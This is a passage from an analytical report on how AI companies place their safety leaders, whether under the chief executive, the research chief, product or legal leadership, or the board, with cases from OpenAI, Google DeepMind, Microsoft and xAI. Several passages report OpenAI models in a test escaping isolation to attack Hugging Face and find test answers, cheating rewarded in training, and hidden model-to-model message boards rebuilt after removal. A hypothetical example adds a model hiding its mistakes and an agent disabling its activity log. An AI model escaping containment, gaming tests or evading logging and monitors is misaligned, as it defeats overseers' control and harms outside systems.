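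It is less clear which safety leader had reported to Altman. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a summary of that report, does not name anyone. The most likely person is Johannes Heidecke, who was in the post during the months before the transfer. He had been head of safety systems for two years when he left in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Altman also advertised the post of head of preparedness himself in December 2025, so whoever filled it may have been meant to report to him as well. Both reporting lines are inferences, and "direct oversight" of a team could also mean that Altman followed its work closely while someone else managed its leader.

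The starting date is uncertain too. In 2024 the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned, and the company moved their researchers into its wider research group. Two weeks later Holmes, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. That describes a general shift in power without identifying anyone's manager.

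Altman's job changed in the meantime. In March 2025 he handed daily operations to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, to focus on research and products, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as Sam Altman pivots to technical focus*. For a safety head, this was probably about as much attention as a chief executive could offer. A year later his priorities were money and buildings, and he gave up the safety teams. The stated reason was the demands on his time, so the case illustrates how a chief executive can end a direct line without any quarrel about safety.

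Insiders' public criticism doesn't reveal much about what access to the chief executive achieved. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint concerns the years before it. Intelligibberish lists later losses, including the departure of Miles Brundage, who advised on OpenAI's readiness for highly capable AI and whose team the company dissolved. In February 2026, a few weeks before the transfer, OpenAI also dissolved its six-person mission alignment team after sixteen months. Both teams were dissolved while Altman oversaw safety, but it isn't established that either reported to him. An insider's account of a launch that Altman delayed, or refused to delay, after hearing from his safety head would be much better evidence.

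### When the direct line works and when it is nominal

The main requirement is a chief executive who will sometimes accept a delay, and no policy can guarantee this. A company can do more to meet the other requirements.

| Condition | Working | Nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The two meet on a fixed schedule, especially before a launch | The chief executive cancels when a launch is close |
| Presence | The safety head takes part in setting launch dates and budgets | The safety head receives the decision afterwards |
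| Information | The chief executive reads the safety head's own findings | Another executive summarizes them first |
| Effect | Some launches change or move after an objection | Every approval arrives on the planned day |
| Disagreement | The safety head can put an objection to the board in writing | The chief executive's answer is final |
| Job security | The board must agree before the chief executive removes the safety head | The chief executive can do it alone |

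No single sign proves much. Approvals may always arrive on time because the safety head approves everything, or because the safety team starts early and fixes problems before the deadline. To tell the difference, someone inside the company can check whether drafts of the launch plan changed after the safety head saw them. An outsider can check, for example, whether the company published its safety assessment before or after it released the model.

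Suppose Tarnbrook moves the Vice President back under the chief executive the following January, with a meeting every two weeks. They hold all six meetings in the first quarter. In the second quarter, the chief executive is raising money, and he attends two meetings, cancels one and sends his chief of staff to the other three. In June, the Vice President still reports to him on the organization chart, but she learns from a press release that the company has promised a customer early access to an untested model.

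The safety head's three meetings with the chief of staff may not have been wasted. She has lost little if he can delay a launch or release more chips on the spot, but if he has to take every question back to the chief executive, he is in practice another layer of management between her and the chief executive.

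## Safety heads who report to the research chief

Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security at OpenAI in March 2026. Safety went to Mark Chen, the research chief, while security, which protects the company's computers and models from intruders, went to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's summary of the report in The Information. Brockman reports to Altman, as shown in *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organization chart last updated on July 16.

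Supporters of this arrangement think a safety team can prevent more problems if it reports to the executive in charge of training the models. Opponents answer that this is the executive the team most often has to contradict. OpenAI is a useful case because its research chief has given reasons for the arrangement and changed it again after four months.

### OpenAI's second reorganization

The July reorganization put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already a vice president of research and led alignment. Chen explained the change in a memo to staff, which Zeff reported in WIRED on July 10, 2026. Saachi Jain filled in for the departing Johannes Heidecke while, according to The Next Web, the company looked for a permanent successor.

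In his memo, Chen gave speed as the reason for the reorganization. He wrote that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." In a separate statement to WIRED, he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A reorganization could solve the coordination problem described in the quoted parts of the memo without giving the safety teams the greater influence promised in the statement.

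OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6 and acknowledged that the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. That fits Chen's remark that the demands on safety were growing. The reorganization happened the same week that OpenAI's models were breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but it wasn't a response to the break-in, because OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its models until July 20.

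The critics quoted by The Next Web think a safety team inside research has less independence than a separate one, and less leverage to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, says this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. The title is a little unfair to Glaese, whose previous job included leading alignment. She probably understands the safety teams' work better than most executives would. But she is now also responsible for research, and she reports to the research chief.

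### The case for integration

Suppose Tarnbrook releases a model every 26 weeks. Its safety tests take four weeks, and retraining a model to remove a serious flaw takes six. The company can find a flaw after training, fix it and still launch on schedule. If Tarnbrook shortens the cycle to eight weeks, the ten weeks of testing and retraining no longer fit. The safety team has to catch the flaw during training, or the company has to launch late or with the flaw. This is the strongest reading of Chen's point about release cycles.

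Whether the safety head should therefore report to the research chief depends on four premises:

1. How safe a model is depends largely on how the company trains it.
2. The research chief controls the training.
3. Safety leaders who report to the research chief learn of training plans earlier and can change them.
4. The research chief will accept changes that cost time or performance.

The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence on how much depends on training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked outside systems, partly to find answers to the test. Attempts to cheat had become more common during an earlier training run, which rewarded them. The models also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models for recognizing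 a broken task or stopping safely. A safety head with a say in the earlier run might have asked for these changes sooner.

But the same post describes failures outside training. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards its public products have. When it later tested a model with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it estimates that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. These protections depend on how the company runs a model as well as how it trains one, and some of them are security work, which had gone to Brockman. So a safety head under Chen is close to only part of the problem. A company could test the first premise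 by sorting its serious failures by whether a change in training or a safeguard around the model would have prevented them.

It is also uncertain how much of the training a research chief controls. Chen's title suggests a great deal, but Brockman told reporters in July that he had spent the previous year concentrating on computing power and "the model execution side", according to Axios. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI's post doesn't name who ordered the pause. If it was Altman or Brockman, the most important decision about training came from outside Chen's part of the company. Records of who approved starting, stopping and restarting large runs would help show who controls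 training.

The third premise is easier to test. Someone inside OpenAI could check whether the safety teams saw training plans earlier after July 2026 than before, and whether the plans changed more often at their request. Earlier access alone wouldn't prove the case for reporting to the research chief, because a company can let the safety head attend research meetings without changing who she or he reports to. Tarnbrook's Vice President of Safety, for example, could have joined the research chief's weekly meetings in March, while she still reported to the chief executive.

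Safety heads who report to the research chief may still have advantages over those who are only invited to his meetings. He is more likely to tell someone whose work he plans every week that he has moved up a training run. He may also lend engineers more readily to a team whose successes count as his own. A fair test would compare safety teams that have the same access to meetings but report to different managers.

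Chen's statement doesn't address the fourth premise, although the conclusion depends on it. Even if a safety head sees every plan and proposes a change in the first week, the research chief can still refuse. The best evidence for the premise would be a run that the research chief delayed or altered at the safety head's request, at a known loss to the company and before any public failure. The pause after the Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence because OpenAI was then dealing with an attack on another firm, though it does show that OpenAI will accept a large delay to its research under enough pressure.

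### The case against

Opponents of this reporting line argue that the research chief has a conflict of interest, which shorter release cycles make worse. A three-week delay for safety work takes up about 12% of a 26-week cycle but 38% of an eight-week one. Shorter cycles make early safety work more necessary, but they also increase the share of the schedule that the research chief gives up by approving it.

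The research chief's written goals would help show how serious this is. If the chief's bonus depends on benchmark scores and launch dates, the critics are probably right to worry. If unresolved safety problems also reduce the chief's pay, the chief has a personal reason to listen to the safety head. It still matters who measures the problems, because research chiefs who can declare a flaw resolved can protect their own pay.

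The second objection is that the research chief can single-handedly settle disputes between safety and research. Since July, some disputes at OpenAI may not reach Chen, because Glaese is responsible for both safety and research. If she runs only part of the research, her safety teams will still clash with other research leaders, and Chen will have to decide. In that case, she may be a better advocate for safety than someone who heads only safety, because she is also a colleague of the people she has to persuade.

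A list of a year's disagreements between the safety head and the research side, with the outcome of each, would help show how much influence the safety head has. If the research side won every time, that would suggest the safety head's position is weak. An even split would be harder to interpret, because a safety head who expects to lose the big arguments may raise only small ones. Interviews with safety staff about the objections they decided not to raise would help show whether that had happened.

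The research chief also decides what goes higher, as he did with Tarnbrook's July finding. An auditor could test whether he softens the news by comparing the safety team's reports with the summaries that reached the chief executive and the board, and checking whether the conclusions are milder in the summaries.

According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, an internal team saw a model leaving messages for other models and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about this message board or understand its importance. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed, but the models had rebuilt the board by July 8.

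Safety had already been under Chen for about two months when that team made its observation. The episode suggests that putting safety closer to research won't by itself get warnings to the right people, but it isn't evidence against putting safety under the research chief in particular. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or its manager, and the information may have been lost between two teams rather than on its way up to an executive. Whoever manages safety, a company needs clear rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI has since promised to make its rules on these points clearer.

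### Google DeepMind without its own chief executive

A reorganization in August 2026 put Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of the whole laboratory. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and also became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, didn't appoint another chief executive for DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (Nolan, August 10, 2026).

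Until August, a safety leader at DeepMind who disagreed with Kavukcuoglu, the technology chief, could in principle take the matter to Hassabis, who ran the laboratory. The next person up is now Pichai, the only remaining chief executive, who also runs search, advertising and the rest of Google. Hassabis can still give advice, but he told staff that he was handing over day-to-day responsibilities to concentrate on the big picture.

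The size of the change is disputed. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, so he may already have had less say than his title implied. A Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Even if it does, autonomy from the rest of Google doesn't give a safety leader inside the laboratory any independence from Kavukcuoglu.

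When Kavukcuoglu took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next large model, had missed three release deadlines, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up with competitors. The engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding abilities, and none of them is quoted as blaming safety tests or saying that anyone had cut them short. Still, an executive who has to get a late model released has a reason to resist another delay.

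It is unclear who manages DeepMind's alignment researchers and who manages the staff who review how its models are used. If both groups report up to Kavukcuoglu, he settles their disputes with the people who build Gemini. If the reviewers report to an executive elsewhere in Google, they are further removed from the launch schedule but may see the model later. Anyone who identifies the two managers should record them separately, because DeepMind's safety groups may report to different executives.

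An internal council that reviews models could offset some of the research chief's power, depending on its rules. If the chief chairs the council, the safety leader gets another chance to persuade him but has no one else to appeal to. The council would matter much more if it had an independent chair and the power to stop a release. The safety leader would also need the right to put a finding on the agenda without the chief's consent. The Future of Life Institute's criticism of DeepMind on this point relied on evidence from before the August change.

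Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his campaign against a contract that let the US military use Google's AI. Turner, a research scientist who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but more junior employees reviewed it first, and Turner never got an answer from the senior ones. Google signed the contract a few weeks later, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. He left on June 9, 2026.

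Turner's objection went straight to Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, and had no visible effect. But Turner was not a safety head, and he objected to a military contract, not to a flaw in a model. Policy staff were a natural choice to review that objection, while a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon might have gone to different people. This is also Turner's own account, and Hassabis may have argued against the contract in private. If the account is accurate, it shows that the head of the laboratory could receive an objection and leave the response to staff who never gave one.

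Turner also challenges an idea close to Chen's. Hassabis told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table so he could help decide safety issues when they came up. Turner argues that if this seat was worth much, it should have produced at least one binding restriction in the contract, though he accepts that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. A safety head's early role in research decisions can fail in the same way if everyone at the meeting hears the objection and then carries on.

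### What departures can and can't tell an outsider

People who distrust these reorganizations often point to the safety leaders who have left. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported one of the clearest protests, by Jan Leike, in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Miles Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Other departures came with a different explanation or none.

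| Person and company | Departure | Reason reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Goldman and Kahn |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Publishing constraints, among others | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
| Lilian Weng, OpenAI | 2024 | Left to co-found a company | Zeff |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | The Pentagon contract | Turner |
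| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | Announced July 2026 | None given in the report | Zeff |
| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | Announced July 2026 | None given in the report | Zeff |

The order of events differs too. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he and its other leader had left, so the departures may have caused the reorganization. Heidecke left after the reorganization in July 2026. The public record is consistent with him leaving because he lost authority, but also with him wanting to leave anyway, in which case his plans could have prompted Chen to reorganize.

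Other staff were leaving too. In roughly the same month, OpenAI lost Altman's second-in-command, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. One source quoted by Axios called the exits an overdue clearing out of weak leaders, while Axios attributed them mainly to a change of strategy. At DeepMind, employees told Nolan that some researchers were leaving for companies whose shares might soon make them rich. To show that safety leaders leave because of whom they report to, a study would have to compare their departure rate with that of other senior staff, before and after each change of manager.

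Whatever the reason for Heidecke's departure, OpenAI lost someone who had been there since 2021 and presumably knew which executives would listen to which arguments. Jain had led safety teams there before, so the company kept some of that experience, but she took over as interim head with a new manager, at a time of rapid releases.

### Conditions and warning signs

The case for this reporting line is strongest when the safety head helps decide what goes into a training run and can propose changes before the company has used most of the computing power. The research chief's goals should include safety results that someone outside research measures. The safety head also needs advance permission to take disputes to the chief executive, because otherwise the research chief would rule on disputes in which they are a party.

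Outsiders can see some of the warning signs, and employees can see most of them:

- **The safety post stays interim.** An interim head has reason to avoid a fight with the manager who will choose the permanent one. A search of a few months is normal for a senior post, so the length matters more than the word. At OpenAI, Jain's status is unclear.
- **The safety head is absent from decisions on training runs.** At Tarnbrook, the Vice President might attend the research chief's general meeting every Monday while he settles the training schedule with four colleagues on Thursdays. She would then have the drawbacks of reporting to him without the early influence that was supposed to justify them.
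- **Only the manager's title changes.** The Next Web reads Glaese's new title as a sign that OpenAI wants safety to remain a named priority. It would mean more if the company also published which launch or training decisions now need her safety teams' agreement.
- **The manager keeps changing.** OpenAI's safety teams moved under Chen in March and under Glaese in July. Each new manager has to learn what the team does and may reopen plans that the last one approved. One such change can be sensible, but a team that has to explain itself every few months has less time to test models.
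- **Safety and security learn of the same problem separately.** This risk is greater when the two report to different executives, as they did at OpenAI after March. A useful check is to take one recent incident and find out when each team first heard of it, and from whom.

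## Safety heads placed under product, legal or policy leadership

Some companies put the safety head under the executive in charge of product, legal or policy. One reason is that the public mostly encounters AI through products. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the complaint goes to the people who run the chatbot. They are also the people closest to the risk, who Schuett thinks should manage it.

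Someone also has to be responsible for meeting legal duties and turning AI laws into instructions for engineers. Microsoft analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal AI rules, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. A large company already employs lawyers, trainers and investigators who handle compliance with privacy or bribery laws, so it can add AI to their work without building a new department.

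### Two managers with different worries

A product chief's success usually depends on launches and growth, while a legal or policy chief's usually depends on avoiding lawsuits, fines and embarrassing headlines.

Suppose Tarnbrook's Vice President of Safety discovers three problems in one week. The company's chatbot has encouraged teenagers to skip meals. A training run is rewarding the next model for hiding its mistakes. And a coding agent that only Tarnbrook's engineers use has switched off its activity log.

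The product chief would care about the teenagers because parents would cancel subscriptions, but he'd want a fix that doesn't make the chatbot less popular. The general counsel would care because parents may sue, and she might withdraw the chatbot from everyone under 18. The other two discoveries don't affect customers yet and may not break any law. Either executive could still take them seriously, but ignoring them wouldn't hurt either one's results that year. A research chief would at least have to deal with the training run, because he is responsible for it.

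The table extends this reasoning. Its entries are inferences from what each manager is responsible for, not findings from a study.

| | Product chief | Legal or policy chief |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to see | Misuse, complaints, failures that drive users away | Legal exposure, broken rules, harms likely to reach the press |
| May miss | Dangers in training, models used only inside the company, harm to people who aren't customers | Dangers in training, models used only inside the company, dangers that no law covers yet |
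| Likely remedy | A filter or a change to the product | A restriction, a warning or a delay |

A legal chief may also affect what the safety team writes down. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand internal memos, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that staff raise warnings by phone, which leaves nothing in writing to pass on to the board. But the law often protects confidential legal advice, so some employees may speak more freely to a lawyer.

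### Microsoft's Copilot team

Microsoft has at least two teams working on responsible AI, its term for safety, fairness and related aims. The Office of Responsible AI, in the legal and policy division, writes rules for the whole company. Another team works inside Microsoft AI, the part of the company that develops the Copilot assistant, and is the clearer example of a safety team placed under product leadership.

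A 2025 advertisement for a *Director* at Microsoft AI to lead responsible AI work on Copilot refers to outcomes that "meet Copilot business goals". The director tells people within Microsoft AI how well Copilot follows the company's principles, and sets targets on that basis. A 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Program Manager Responsible AI* at Microsoft AI places the team in the day-to-day development and delivery of Copilot. Both posts involve working with the Office of Responsible AI. The director's manager has not been identified. The director also isn't Microsoft's safety head, so this case shows more about how product leadership affects a team than about how it affects the top safety post.

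A team this close to the product can probably change a lot before a launch. Microsoft's listed safeguards for its consumer products include instructions to the model, filters, responses to users who mention suicide, age limits and parental controls. Such a team would have a harder time changing how the underlying model was trained, especially when another company supplied it.

Critics would point out that someone with business goals has a reason to choose the mildest safeguard. Microsoft argues that early involvement helps both sides. Its *Responsible AI*, an undated article about internal projects, describes the company's reviews as guidance for engineers rather than hurdles. Monika Gupta, a manager there, recalls that engineers used to hold back because they weren't sure how to use AI responsibly. She says they now trust the AI tools more because responsible practices are built into them.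 Gupta works in Microsoft's IT department, whose projects include an agent that helps staff find dishes at campus restaurants. Her experience may not apply to a product with millions of users and a launch date.

Companies can also cut product-side teams. In 2023 Microsoft cut the team that tied its AI principles to product design but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the principles into rules, according to Fudzilla's *Microsoft fires those responsible for its AI ethics*. Microsoft responded that it was still investing in responsible AI and had added people over the previous six years. Both accounts can be true, because a company can add AI ethics staff overall while its designers lose the colleagues who helped them apply the rules.

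### xAI after its reorganization

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started from a different arrangement. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led both research and safety until he announced his departure on February 10, 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). That combination resembles Mia Glaese's job at OpenAI more than a product placement.

Musk then presented a new structure with four main divisions. AIChief's *Unpacking xAI's mass exodus* lists them as the main Grok model and its voice version, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate entire companies digitally. None of them is a safety division. If safety work continued, the people running these four divisions were presumably responsible for it, which would put safety under product leadership. The public record doesn't establish who led safety after Ba or who managed that person.

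One former xAI employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, and said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Another called safety "a dead org". Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", as quoted in MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), and said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to work faster. The critics are anonymous, and these articles quote them second-hand.

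Musk's answer resembles the first line of the Three Lines Model but leaves out the second, the specialists who challenge the first line's work. When safety is everyone's job, it may be unclear who can ask for a three-week delay. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach of a danger threshold to a release decision, so a bad test result wouldn't automatically stop a release.

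Some of the trouble at xAI began before the reorganization. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) covers a July 2025 launch. Devin Kim, a former engineer, claims in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A court would have to decide whether his claims are true. If Ba was already in charge of safety, the loss of a separate safety leader can't explain the launch or the firing.

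The same article mentions the worldwide uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. A product chief is well placed to see this kind of misuse because it happens publicly, in the product itself. But the people in the pictures often aren't the customers, and a feature that harms them can still attract users, so product leaders may have little reason to act on a risk even when they see it first.

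### The open question at Meta

We have not established which executive Meta's safety leads report to, though the answer may well be public. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta from sixth to fourth place in its summer 2026 index. It credits the company with describing in more detail how it identifies risks, and with rewarding outsiders who report flaws, including flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Neither measure depends on whether Meta's safety leads report to a product, research or policy executive.

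A search for Meta's reporting lines could start with the people who decide how to respond to a report of a catastrophic flaw and the people who handle complaints from users of Meta's apps. If the two groups have different managers, Meta may divide safety work between two of these kinds of leadership.

### Who manages Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, best fits the definition of a safety head at Microsoft, although her work also covers fairness and transparency. It is unclear who she reports to directly.

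Her office belongs to Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs (CELA), according to two Microsoft job advertisements, *Assistant General Counsel, Responsible AI* (February 2025) and *Principal Technical Program Manager, Responsible AI* (September 2025). Brad Smith, the company's president and vice chair, oversees CELA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* (2025). Briefly's *Leaked Microsoft organizational chart shows the 16 executives helping Satya Nadella* lists Smith among the chief executive's direct reports.

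If Crampton reports to Smith, she is two layers below Nadella, but there may be another manager in between. Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president of the Trusted Technology Group, signed the June 2025 post *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* ahead of Crampton (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). If Crampton's office was part of Hutson's group, she was probably three layers below Nadella. Her manager could also be Jonathan Palmer, who became chief legal officer in September 2025. Guidance from other industries warns against putting compliance officers under a company's top lawyer. The Information's *Org Chart* of Microsoft's legal staff may show who Crampton reports to.

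However, Microsoft writes in its own article that the office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". Most likely, the office briefs directors while CELA manages it. In its 2026 report, Microsoft writes that its responsible AI leaders regularly engage with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. It isn't clear whether that gives Crampton a second line to the board.

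Smith's division also handles government affairs and public controversies, according to Briefly. An executive with those duties has a strong reason to prevent scandals, but also a reason to play down problems once they exist. Microsoft says in its defense that Smith shares oversight of AI with others. He leads its Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and the council's members are corporate vice presidents from across the business.

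### Rules, engineers and disagreements

Crampton's office writes the rules, and engineers in the product groups build most of the safeguards. Microsoft describes the process for its IT department as follows:

1. During design, the engineers register the new system and answer questions about it. Some answers, such as a plan to release it outside the company, trigger extra requirements.
2. A "champion", an employee from the same part of the company who knows the rules, reviews an assessment of the system's possible impact.
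3. Before release, the engineers document the data, the potential harms and the safeguards. Experts from Crampton's office, security and privacy review systems that use generative AI or have sensitive uses.
4. If the project meets all the requirements, it goes live.

Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says engineers must notify the office of any sensitive use, meaning one that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. The office depends partly on engineers to describe their projects correctly, though Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch wrong answers.

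From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 sensitive uses. It presents these figures as a sign of rigor, but they don't show how often reviewers changed or stopped a launch.

It is also unclear who has the final say when an engineer and a reviewer disagree about an ordinary product. The Council can set direction, but it holds oversight meetings only once a quarter, too rarely to settle a dispute that arises nine days before a launch. The vice president who wants the launch might also be a member of the Council.

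Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the final decision on the most advanced models to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who receive the test results and a recommendation. The framework doesn't name the officers, but they are probably Smith and Scott, in which case Nadella could settle a disagreement between them. The choice of delegate matters because the framework doesn't bar the officers from choosing someone who is also responsible for the launch. Microsoft is stricter about outside testing, and requires the people who decide whether to bring in experts to be independent of the model's developers.

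### What a legal office looks for

The definition of a sensitive use covers what a system could do to people who use it or have it used on them. Nearly 30% of the 450 cases (about 135) were systems built for particular customers, including roughly 28 in health care and life sciences and 13 in finance. A lawyer would recognize most of these risks immediately. An odd result in a training run wouldn't fit the definition unless someone connected it to a foreseeable use.

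The law also shapes which models get the closest attention. In February 2026 Microsoft aligned the scope of its framework with regulations, and it now screens every model covered by the European, Californian or New York rules for advanced AI, along with models it has substantially retrained. Product leaders can't easily argue their way out of a legal requirement, but a model outside those laws may get only the company's general review, even if the safety staff are worried about it.

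The same framework suggests that safety work placed under legal leadership can still cover training. Microsoft screens these models during and after the first stage of training, after later training, and again before release. It also commits to pausing development if it can't reduce a risk enough.

The weakest part of Microsoft's framework covers models that escape human control. Microsoft defines four levels of danger for biological weapons and for cyberattacks, and models at the upper two need further review. For loss of control, it is still studying how to test a model and how much risk to accept. The framework also defines the danger as one that appears "when deployed", but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Microsoft's later transparency report partly addresses this gap by acknowledging that people can also lose control of a model during testing and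 calling for safeguards and monitoring at that stage.

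## Reporting to the board of directors

Microsoft writes that its Office of Responsible AI "reports into" the board. Companies use such phrases for at least four arrangements:

1. The board manages the safety head. Directors set her goals and pay and can dismiss her.
2. The safety head has a second line to the board. An executive manages her, but she can go to the directors without asking him.
3. The board must approve certain decisions, such as the release of a dangerous model.
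4. The board hears about decisions afterwards.

In July, Tarnbrook found that its new model could help people break into a hospital's network. If the board managed the Vice President of Safety, she would phone the director in charge of safety, who would have to tell her what to do next. If she had a second reporting line to the board, she could make the same call while working for the research chief, but the release would go ahead unless the directors stepped in. If the board had to approve the release, the company couldn't ship the model without a vote, though the directors might vote after reading only the research chief's one-line summary. If the board only heard about decisions afterwards, it would learn of the finding from its September papers, when it could only change the rules for the next model.

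The arrangements also ask different things of the directors.

| Arrangement | Time | Expertise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board manages the safety head | Frequent meetings all year, plus pay and performance reviews | Enough to set goals for technical work and judge the results | Her plans, results, staffing and computing power |
| Second line to the board | A few private meetings a year, and urgent calls | Enough to tell a serious dispute from an ordinary one | Her own account and the executives' reply |
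| Board approves decisions | Meetings timed to releases | Enough to question the case for a release | Full test results and objections, before the vote |
| Board hears afterwards | An item at an ordinary meeting | Enough to ask good questions | A fair summary, including who objected |

A right of approval works much better together with a second reporting line, because directors who can approve or reject a decision may otherwise lack the facts to judge it. The right of approval also gives them a fixed moment to use what they may learn through that line.

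None of the seven companies in the earlier table is known to have its board manage the safety head. Outside directors usually have other jobs, and directors who meet once a quarter can't settle weekly arguments about staff and chips. An executive would have to manage the safety head day to day, so the safety head would report functionally to the board and administratively to the executive, as internal auditors do.

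### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to oversee major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member at first but left the same year. People saw his departure as making the panel more independent, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds the models. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. OpenAI agreed to these rights with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it needed approval from California and Delaware for a new business structure. OpenAI also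 promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations. The agreement probably makes the committee harder to weaken than one that exists only in company policy.

It is not entirely clear how much power the committee has over releases. O'Brien reports that it can halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met," which is a weaker power unless the committee can enforce its requests. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but he thought the commitments might have no effect in practice.

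In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the SSC. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is also a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear the company's directors discuss a launch but can't vote with them. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described his position less exactly, as a seat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

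Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He can probably read a set of safety results and see which test is missing without an executive to interpret them, but he still depends on the company to send him the results. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

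### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each it defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. A decision passes through several groups:

1. Staff test the model and send a report on its abilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
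2. The group judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
4. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The SSC oversees these decisions.

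The main text of the framework doesn't require the SSC's consent for a release. The SSC's role is therefore closest to that of a board that is told about decisions and can intervene if needed. In practice it may be involved earlier, since OpenAI wrote in an update on its safety practices that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety head may go to the SSC alone. In the same update, OpenAI promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of its safety and security teams. This could mean a private meeting with Saachi Jain, or a presentation by people her managers have chosen, with those managers in the room. The framework lets any employee report a suspected violation through the company's general policy on raising concerns, but its main text gives the safety head no private access to the committee.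 If such a right exists, it is most likely in Appendix B, which covers decision-making. Staff can always write to the directors, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, but a right to report would also require someone to listen.

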